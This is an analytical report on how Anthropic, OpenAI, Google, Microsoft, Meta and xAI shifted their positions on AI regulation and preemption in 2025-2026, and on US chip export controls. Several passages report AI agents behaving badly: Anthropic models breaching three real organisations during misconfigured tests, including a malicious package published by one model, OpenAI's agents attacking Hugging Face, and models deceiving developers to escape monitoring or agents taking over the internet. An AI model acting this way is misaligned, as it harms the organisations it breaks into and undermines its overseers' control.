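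Amodei saw that evidence in Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's summary of the framework, Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same ability could use those flaws to break into hospitals or banks. Legislators now had a real example of a dangerous capability, built by a company that could describe how it had tested for it.

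Mythos is stronger evidence for rules on cyberattacks than for rules on the other risks. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. Finding software flaws also differs from making a virus, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first. But the framework's duties are mostly testing and reporting, and it is reasonable for a lab to test for a danger before anyone has proved that it exists.

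Amodei also gave a political explanation. He wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and data collection were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". He added that public concern had made policymakers unusually open to action. Anthropic may therefore have held back partly because it did not know what rules to ask for and partly because it did not expect to get them. Mythos changed both at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. If the political constraint was the main one, Anthropic might have supported stronger rules sooner under a Congress more open to regulation.

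Amodei's explanation can be tested against Anthropic's earlier statements, which did contain a trigger, though a loose one. The October 2024 post named cyber and biological dangers and gave governments eighteen months to act, a period that ended in April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement. In the June 2025 op-ed, Amodei presented transparency as a way for Congress to learn whether it needed to do more.

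*The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, gives the clearest version of this principle. It argues for starting with transparency laws and making the rules proportionately stronger if strong evidence of risk emerges. Lawfare quotes his condition that the search for evidence be "intellectually honest", so that it could also show a lack of danger. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his view that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". The essay came out less than five months before the framework, so Anthropic did not invent the principle to justify its new position.

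But Amodei never said what evidence would be strong enough. In January he thought the time for targeted legislation might be approaching in biology, but the evidence he cited in June came from cybersecurity. In the 2025 op-ed, he had also said that a Google model had come close to being able to assist cyberattacks, and he took that as a reason for transparency. Mythos differs greatly from the Google model, but only in degree, and Anthropic decided after the fact that Mythos was strong enough evidence.

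### Test incidents and the pacing essay

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Two weeks earlier, Hugging Face had revealed the attack by OpenAI's agents.

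The framework Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier would probably not have required this disclosure. It defines a critical safety incident as the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophe, loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Breaking into three companies during a badly configured test does not easily fit any of these categories. OpenAI's blueprint had a similar gap.

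In September Amodei went from asking for rules on dangerous models to asking for limits on how fast labs build them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that he feared a group of AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed three steps. Labs would give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

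Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take without falling behind. This fits the February revision, in which the company dropped its promise to slow down alone. It fits less well with the June essay, in which Amodei wrote that AI might one day need much stricter control, like nuclear materials, but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he wanted to slow the whole field. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a reasonable explanation for the change.

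### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft federal bill to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework. Under the draft, labs would publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the labs and their models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* added that labs could pay the evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the result.

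If an evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department or officer could suspend a model's development or use.

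The draft was weaker than the June framework because it set a higher bar for acting on a risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model would give amateurs substantial help in making a pathogen, and that someone will probably use it for that within a few years. The framework would let an agency act on a finding of "significant risk", but under the draft someone would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, which is hard to show before anybody has begun to plan an attack.

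Advocates of safety rules reacted angrily. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their responses in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad", but Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it "pretty reasonable" and more than any other lab had offered. Bullock preferred its auditing clauses to the FRONTIER Act's because evaluators would work on a continuing basis and have better access to information. But he found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write further rules, and was surprised that it did not require the government to license evaluators.

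Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly within days. He said Anthropic had shared the text with a few offices that wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the reply, objected that a draft bill shows what its author is asking for. Cimino's defence plausibly explains missing provisions, such as the pacing ideas, which were a month old, but it doesn't explain why the draft contained new obstacles to blocking a model.

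The draft would have preempted state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed Anthropic's June test because it was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode found a clause that looked designed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders suspending a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

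Cimino replied that since 2024 Anthropic had said Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". The June 2026 framework is consistent with that, but in the June 2025 op-ed a transparency law would have been enough. He said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states. He conceded much of the criticism by promising to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also argued that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety bill that left state regulation untouched.

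Calvin objected most strongly to what Commerce would have to prove to block a model. It would need to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its view. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but the bill does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin concluded that a court might find it harder to stop a dangerous model under the bill than under existing law.

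Cimino compared the procedure to the urgent court orders that officials can already seek over dangerous workplaces. He thought courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody used the power. Mowshowitz pointed out that workplace regulators can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should stop an AI model first and argue afterwards, since some mistakes could not be undone. The FRONTIER Act works roughly that way, because the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order and then justify it at a hearing.

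Anthropic had an unusually good reason to want a judge involved. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June that summer, officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. No court had reviewed the restrictions. The administration had also banned the company from Pentagon work in February. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still limit the emergency powers if they did not trust a president to use them fairly.

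However, protecting labs from a vindictive official does not require such a high burden of proof. Congress could let a judge review an order within days, require equal treatment of all labs, and still allow a suspension when the danger is serious but not yet imminent. Anthropic's own framework had suggested most of these safeguards. It is also unclear how well the draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national-security authorities or export controls, but it barred every other agency from suspending a model, so a court might have had to decide which prevailed.

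**Risk thresholds.** Cimino said the figures of $1 billion and 50 people came directly from California's SB 53, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. But SB 53 uses the figures to define which catastrophes a lab must plan for, while the draft also used them to decide when a court could stop a model. A model likely to cause $600 million of damage and no deaths would therefore have stayed on the market. Mowshowitz added that the attack on Hugging Face fell far below the threshold, although any reasonable person would think a lab should have to report it.

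Bores asked how anyone who had watched the summer's incidents could still think that proposals written in June were sufficient. Cimino pointed to two additions. A court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, and labs would have to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. The reporting requirement would have covered the kind of incident Anthropic had disclosed in July. Mowshowitz agreed that the power to halt internal use was a big improvement, but thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on evaluator shopping, stricter incident reports and ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry.

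The parts about internal use and containment show Anthropic responding to evidence. But the same document also changed the conditions on blocking a model in ways that make dangerous models harder to stop, and no incident that summer gave a reason to do so. The best explanation for that change is the government's treatment of Anthropic in February and June.

### After the leak

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic would change the bill. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

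Another of those proposals came from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Around 23 October, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that the senators were close to introducing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The headline does not describe the disagreements, so Anthropic could have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one. The report is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's influence than of its position.

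After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed on 19 November that stricter state laws stay in force under the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

Labs would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the compulsory tests, which would address Bullock's complaint about unlicensed evaluators. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept pace. Labs could still be sued even if they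 followed the rules. Federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could impose stricter ones.

The most novel idea is a delay of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the delay to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the delay limits how fast the cycle can run and gives people time to examine each model.

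Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wanted the law to require. It also postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of employees from technical teams had already moved to work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were due to join them.

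| Date | What labs would have to do | When federal law could displace state law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Publish safety policies and how they test models | Once a national transparency standard exists |
| June 2026 | Also undergo outside evaluation, with options for blocking a model | Only under a regime as strong as the framework, and only for the functions it covers |
| October 2026 (draft bill) | Publication, registered evaluators, suspension by a judge for imminent catastrophes | On disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
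| November 2026 | Also assess risks before training, admit embedded evaluators and wait before using a model to build its successor | Only where state law is weaker |

Anthropic moved from the October draft to a federal floor in about six weeks. In that time, critics had attacked the draft, voters had elected a Congress more willing to regulate, and Trahan had already proposed a floor. No comparable new evidence about AI risk explains the change. Cimino had described the draft's preemption as necessary for a deal, and Amodei may simply have returned to his real preference once he no longer thought it was. Even then, Anthropic's terms would have depended on what it thought Congress would accept.

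The new proposals satisfied few people outside the company. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described their "chilly reception". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported objections that the plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still rejected a pause because he thought it was infeasible and would probably let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

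### Do the proposals suit Anthropic's business?

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposed. Anthropic would benefit from some of them because it already published safety frameworks and system cards and had begun working with embedded evaluators. A reputation for safety is also more valuable when governments take safety seriously. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practices.

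The waiting period would also cost a lab less revenue than it might seem, because the lab could still sell a new model to customers during the 60 or 90 days. The delay applies only to using the model in research on its successors, whereas a compulsory review before release would delay revenue. But the wait would slow a leading lab's research, and Amodei thinks Anthropic's influence depends partly on staying near the front.

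A limit on the pace of the whole industry would also help the leading lab stay ahead. This would benefit Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue by mid-2026, but a lab that sincerely feared a race would want the same limit.

The October draft is better evidence for the commercial explanation, because safety and the company's interests conflicted. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's business interests had won, and that a weak law could forestall a stronger one just when Congress was ready to act. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded more narrowly that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch able to stop it at any moment. Piper's explanation fits the details better. A lab concerned only with its costs would have tried to weaken the audits and publication duties, but Anthropic kept those and focused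 on limiting the government's power to shut a model down.

Other choices are hard to explain by self-interest. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have freed it from state rules for a decade, and funded a campaign against preemption that annoyed the administration. In June and November, it also refused to ask for protection from lawsuits, although liability for a catastrophe is the one cost it cannot insure against. OpenAI had asked the White House for that protection in 2025.

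## What did Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted binding federal rules by the autumn of 2026, after asking for much less in 2025. Both companies earn most of their income by selling access to frontier models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI saw the same models improve and dealt with the same administration, but most of their income comes from elsewhere. Google and Meta sell advertising, Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. If better models or a new president were enough to change a lab's position, these four should have changed theirs in much the same way.

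### Google

On 13 March 2025, the same day as OpenAI, Google responded to the White House's request for ideas. The request drew more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found that preemption of state laws was a common theme in companies' submissions.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preempting state laws "that affect frontier AI models". Google put preemption after energy, chip exports and research funding, whereas OpenAI had put it first. OpenAI had proposed preemption only for labs that joined a voluntary partnership, but Google attached no condition, so a lab would have been exempt from state rules even if it showed the government nothing.

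The scope of Google's request is unclear. Its summary complained about state laws on "frontier AI development", which would include SB 1047 but not a law about hiring software. But the word "affect" could cover many more laws, such as Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which affects Gemini if a bank uses it to screen loan applicants.

Google proposed no federal duties to replace the state ones. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, write security guidelines and help develop a private evaluation industry. Existing regulators would deal with particular uses of AI. This is close to the "hub and spoke" system Google had recommended in 2023, so its view of federal regulation had hardly changed, but it had become more opposed to state regulation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 unless amended, which left room for some California law. By 2025 it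 was calling the whole subject a federal prerogative.

Google also wanted Washington to promote "home government" testing to other countries. A lab would work with its own government on tests for national-security dangers, and other governments would accept the result. For example, if the Commerce Department tested whether a new Gemini model could help people make biological weapons, France would let Google sell the model there without running its own test. But the American test would be voluntary, so a country with compulsory testing would have to rely on labs volunteering. OpenAI made a similar proposal to California five months later.

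Google thought that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for it, and that developers should not be liable for misuse by customers. This is reasonable when a hospital builds its own tool on Gemini and Google cannot see how the tool works. It is harder to defend when an attacker uses a model with weak safeguards, because only the developer could have strengthened them. Anthropic had told California in 2024 that the developer should share liability in such a case.

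Separately from safety, Google wanted to preserve fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission, so that labs could train on publicly available copyrighted work without long negotiations. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* noted that this annoyed people in the entertainment industry. Across the two requests, Google wanted federal law to permit training and to displace state laws that might burden it.

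Google wrote in its filing that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and that this was beginning to change under the new administration. It still recommended keeping the existing guidelines on how federal agencies use AI, including for national security.

A month earlier, Google had removed a promise from its AI principles. The 2018 version ruled out weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms, according to DatacenterDynamics. In a blog post defending the change, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) and described a global competition for AI leadership that democracies should win. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with international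 law.

This was a promise about Google's own conduct, so it is not strictly a policy position, but it shows which reasons the company found persuasive. Rapid progress explains why Google would revise a document from 2018, but not why weapons became acceptable. Competition between countries does explain the change on weapons, but in February 2025 that competition was not new, while the administration was. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the revision came weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Trump's inauguration. When AFP asked about the revision, a spokesperson referred the agency to the blog post, which did not mention the dropped promises.

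Google's position on binding federal rules in 2026 is less clear. It signed the voluntary White House accord in September, but OpenAI also signed while asking Congress for mandatory rules, so signing does not show whether a company wants a law. CCIA's campaign for a single national standard is weak evidence of what Google itself would accept in exchange for one.

### Microsoft

In 2023 Microsoft had proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them, so its position had further to shift than Google's. Its president, Brad Smith, testified on 8 May 2025 at the hearing where Altman called prior approval "disastrous". In his written statement, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), he did not mention licensing, frontier safety rules or preemption. He asked for faster permits for the electricity grid, half a million new electricians over the next decade, more AI training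 for workers and better access to government data.

*Senate Hearing 119-143* records that Cruz asked all four witnesses about European-style prior approval. Microsoft's Smith agreed with Altman and said the country should be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. Microsoft had therefore abandoned its 2023 support for licensing, which is a form of preapproval. Smith did not acknowledge the earlier position or explain the change.

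Smith's answer can be read more generously, since he had only a few seconds to give it and "very careful" is weaker than "never". He also kept some of the old plan by supporting security standards at data centres that receive exported American chips. But he knew the subject well, having praised a Senate framework with a licensing body less than two years before.

Smith still believed that somebody should approve a model before its release. He told Sen. John Hickenlooper that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, where the two companies "decide together whether something is safe to deploy", and that Microsoft had another internal board for its own applications. The 2023 plan would have given a government agency the final say, but by 2025 Smith was describing a system in which the companies had it.

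The evidence for Microsoft's stance on the ten-year moratorium comes from press reports. Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist* cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was lobbying for the measure alongside Google, Meta and Amazon. iAfrica reported that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had just argued that regulation "done properly" could speed up progress. The two positions would be compatible if Microsoft wanted federal rules to replace state ones, but the moratorium contained no federal rules. Alternatively, Horvitz may have been speaking as a scientist, with no part in the lobbying.

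By July 2026 Microsoft's Brad Smith had a different complaint about Washington, objecting to "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026). "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he told Fortune, according to The Next Web's *The US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). His concern followed the June export-control order against Anthropic. Microsoft's cloud customers depend on models from OpenAI and others, so a similar order against OpenAI could have suddenly cut off some of their access.

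Smith wanted more rules than existed at the time, but he didn't say which ones. His statement is consistent with a law that lets an agency block models after following a published procedure, and with a law that forbids such orders altogether. Microsoft also did not join the September accord.

### Who signed the EU code?

The European code of practice gives the clearest comparison, because all six labs had to decide whether to sign the same text in the summer of 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for every developer of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary and gives a company more legal certainty about how to comply with the AI Act.

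The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find another way to show that it meets the Act's remaining duties. Meta did not sign.

Signing was probably the easiest way for Google to comply with a law it disliked, so its signature is poor evidence of enthusiasm. In March it had urged the US government to oppose overly broad disclosure rules and cited the EU as an example. Meta's refusal is better evidence of its views because refusing meant giving up a benefit.

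Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Kroet (2025). He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. If he was right about the scope, the code could create uncertainty even though it is supposed to provide certainty, because a company that signed could have to answer for commitments the law never required. The other five labs at least partly accepted the same text.

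xAI made the opposite choice from the one a lab would make if it wanted to avoid safety rules. The safety chapter is the part written for frontier developers, and in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* the company gave its support for AI safety as the reason for signing it. Its objections were to the rest of the code.

### Meta

Until 2025, Meta's resistance to regulation had a practical basis, since it could not recall the Llama models it had released openly.

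That basis has since weakened. On 30 July 2025, less than two weeks after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which of its most capable models it released openly. In April 2026 the company replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not publish, so it can withdraw the model from its customers just as OpenAI can withdraw GPT-6. In August Meta did publish the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers for open models.

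Meta's opposition to release controls did not soften noticeably for the models it keeps closed, although one might expect it to if openness had been the main reason for that opposition. In September, after Amodei proposed that industry and governments pace AI development together, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

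The delay is decent evidence that a lab can hold back a model without a law requiring it, but weaker evidence that every lab would. Postponing a model costs Meta much less than it costs Anthropic, because Meta has advertising income. Zuckerberg's argument also depends on each lab recognising its own dangerous models, but OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI knew.

Meta's actions suggest that it leans towards preemption of state law. It was reportedly among the companies lobbying for the moratorium, and it set up its own super PACs for state races. Neither is a stated position on what a federal law should contain.

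### xAI

In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before a disaster. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and supported SB 1047 in 2024. But in 2026 his company xAI was in court trying to stop a state from regulating AI.

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a 2024 law that Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the broadest state measure on how businesses use AI. The law requires developers and users of AI tools to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that it would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

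The lawsuit does not contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. A bill about pandemics and cyberattacks has little in common with one about biased loan decisions, and Musk has long complained that other companies train political views into their chatbots. The larger difficulty lies in the legal arguments. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, from a law firm, lists four:

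- The law compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint, contrary to the First Amendment.
- It regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens interstate commerce.
- Key provisions are too vague.
- It violates the Equal Protection Clause.

If a court accepted only the vagueness claim, Colorado could rewrite the unclear provisions and other states' laws would be unaffected. The commerce claim is a much greater threat to those laws. California's SB 53 also covers developers based elsewhere, so a broad ruling for xAI could threaten it and the New York and Illinois laws. The speech claim might also threaten these laws because they require labs to publish safety plans, though courts usually accept requirements to disclose facts more readily than requirements to express opinions. A complete victory for xAI would have somewhat the same effect as the failed moratorium on state AI laws.

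The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the administration's first use of the courts to limit state power over AI. The law had been due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It went on hold while xAI sought an injunction, and Colorado's legislators considered replacing or amending it.

The lawsuit is firmer evidence of xAI's position than most of what the company has produced, because xAI paid lawyers to argue it and risked losing. Musk risked much less in his other interventions. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. Altman also agreed, and he pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded outside evaluators. Musk's post is consistent with what he has said since 2017, but it leaves open which of Amodei's three steps he would accept as law.

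### The six labs compared

None of the six labs prominently requested preemption in 2023, so the table starts that comparison in 2025. "Less" and "more" mean that a lab was asking for less or more binding regulation than in the previous column.

| Lab | Binding rules, 2023 | Binding rules, 2025 | Binding rules, late 2026 | Preemption, 2025 | Preemption, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licensing agency | Less: voluntary partnership | More: mandatory duties and federal tests that cannot block a model | For labs that cooperate | Once a federal framework is in place |
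| Anthropic | Compulsory tests before release | Less: published safety plans | More: compulsory testing, and government power to block | Once a national transparency standard exists | Only of weaker state laws |
| Google | Existing regulators, no new agency | Same, with voluntary testing | Unclear: signed the voluntary accord | For laws that affect frontier models | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Licences for top models and data centres | Less: warned against preapproval | Possibly more: wants complete, transparent rules | Reported lobbying for the moratorium | Unclear |
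| Meta | No licensing | Same: refused the EU code | Same: voluntary accord, no industry slowdown | Reported lobbying for the moratorium | Unclear |
| xAI | Musk wanted a "referee" | Some: signed the EU safety chapter | Unclear: voluntary accord, Musk backs pacing | Unclear | Sued to overturn Colorado's law |

Company size does not predict support for regulation in the way critics of regulatory capture expect. Google, Microsoft and Meta could most easily afford the audits and paperwork, but in 2026 none of them called for regulation in as much detail as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But OpenAI and Anthropic are hardly small any more, and xAI is backed by one of the world's largest companies. With only six companies to compare, the answer depends on which ones count as large.

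Dependence on frontier sales fits 2026 better, but the two most dependent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed federal testing. They had the strongest commercial reason to oppose it, because a delayed release hurts them most. They may have needed rules more than the others did, because a lab that relies on selling its models can't easily slow down while its rivals carry on, and it suffers most if customers stop trusting AI. Google and Meta have less at stake and could stay quiet. They would also benefit from any preemption that OpenAI won from Congress, without having offered anything for it.

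This explanation doesn't fit 2025 well. OpenAI depended on frontier sales then too, yet it asked for voluntary rules. Its business model stayed the same, so that can't by itself explain why the company changed its position twice, although it may explain why OpenAI and Google responded differently to the same event.

Microsoft and OpenAI make the most useful comparison because they sell many of the same models. Both supported licensing in 2023, and both spoke against prior approval at the same hearing in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI published a list of duties for Congress to impose, while Microsoft's Brad Smith asked only for clear rules. Since their shared products can't explain that difference, it more likely came from something particular to OpenAI, such as pressure from its staff, its approaching stock market listing or the conduct of its own agents.

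## Why do the labs disagree about chip export controls?

US chip export controls limit which countries can buy advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They mainly restrict manufacturers such as Nvidia, but they also affect labs that want data centres abroad or compete with Chinese developers. The labs disagree about these controls more than about safety rules. Anthropic has wanted them tightened since at least the start of 2025, while Microsoft and Google objected when the controls limited their cloud businesses. OpenAI has changed its position several times.

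### How the rules changed

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences, which it rarely granted, for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip, the H100, that exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, when the Commerce Department removed connection speed from the criteria. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed but faster memory, so it was still good for running trained models. In December 2024 the administration extended the controls to the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

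In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration extended the controls to most of the world with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which put countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies, which could buy chips almost freely.
- Tier 2 was most of the world. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* noted that it ranged from Singapore, which can buy American fighter jets, to Yemen. Each country could import about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, not counting small orders.
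- Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy almost none.

American cloud companies could exceed the Tier 2 caps with government approval, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company with a million chips could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Poland. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it applied to the labs' products as well as Nvidia's.

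On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It began making deals with individual governments instead, starting in the Gulf.

Trump reversed his policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 there, in July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 the administration cleared the H200, a far more powerful chip, for approved Chinese customers. The government's share of those sales was 25%, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

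Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. Their figures come from licensing records that a House committee chair released. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that a data centre operator may need a licence even for chips it already owns if it starts supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

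Congress has meanwhile been working on three bills that would make the controls harder for a president to trade away. The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed the most of the three. As introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by joint resolution. Trump could have vetoed the resolution, so Congress would have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

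Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. According to the Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, negotiators settled on a ban of at least 18 months on chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Trump already opposed selling Blackwell to China, so the bill as reported would write his current policy into law and leave H200 sales legal.

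| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls, tightened in 2023 and 2024 | Require licences to sell advanced chips and equipment to China | In force, with weaker chips allowed |
| Diffusion rule | Capped chip imports in most countries | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| H20 sales | Reach China under licence | Allowed again since July 2025 |
| H200 sales | Reach approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% government share | Allowed case by case; Nvidia says it has stopped |
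| Overseas data centre rule | Requires licences to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power | In force since 19 November |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China; limits remote access | Agreed for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, with US controls as a fallback | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
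| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking of exported AI chips | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |

Sen. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle in the negotiations on 3 December by approving the inclusion of the three bills in the defence bill. The three bills will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

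### What did DeepSeek show?

Much of the argument over whether the controls work concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

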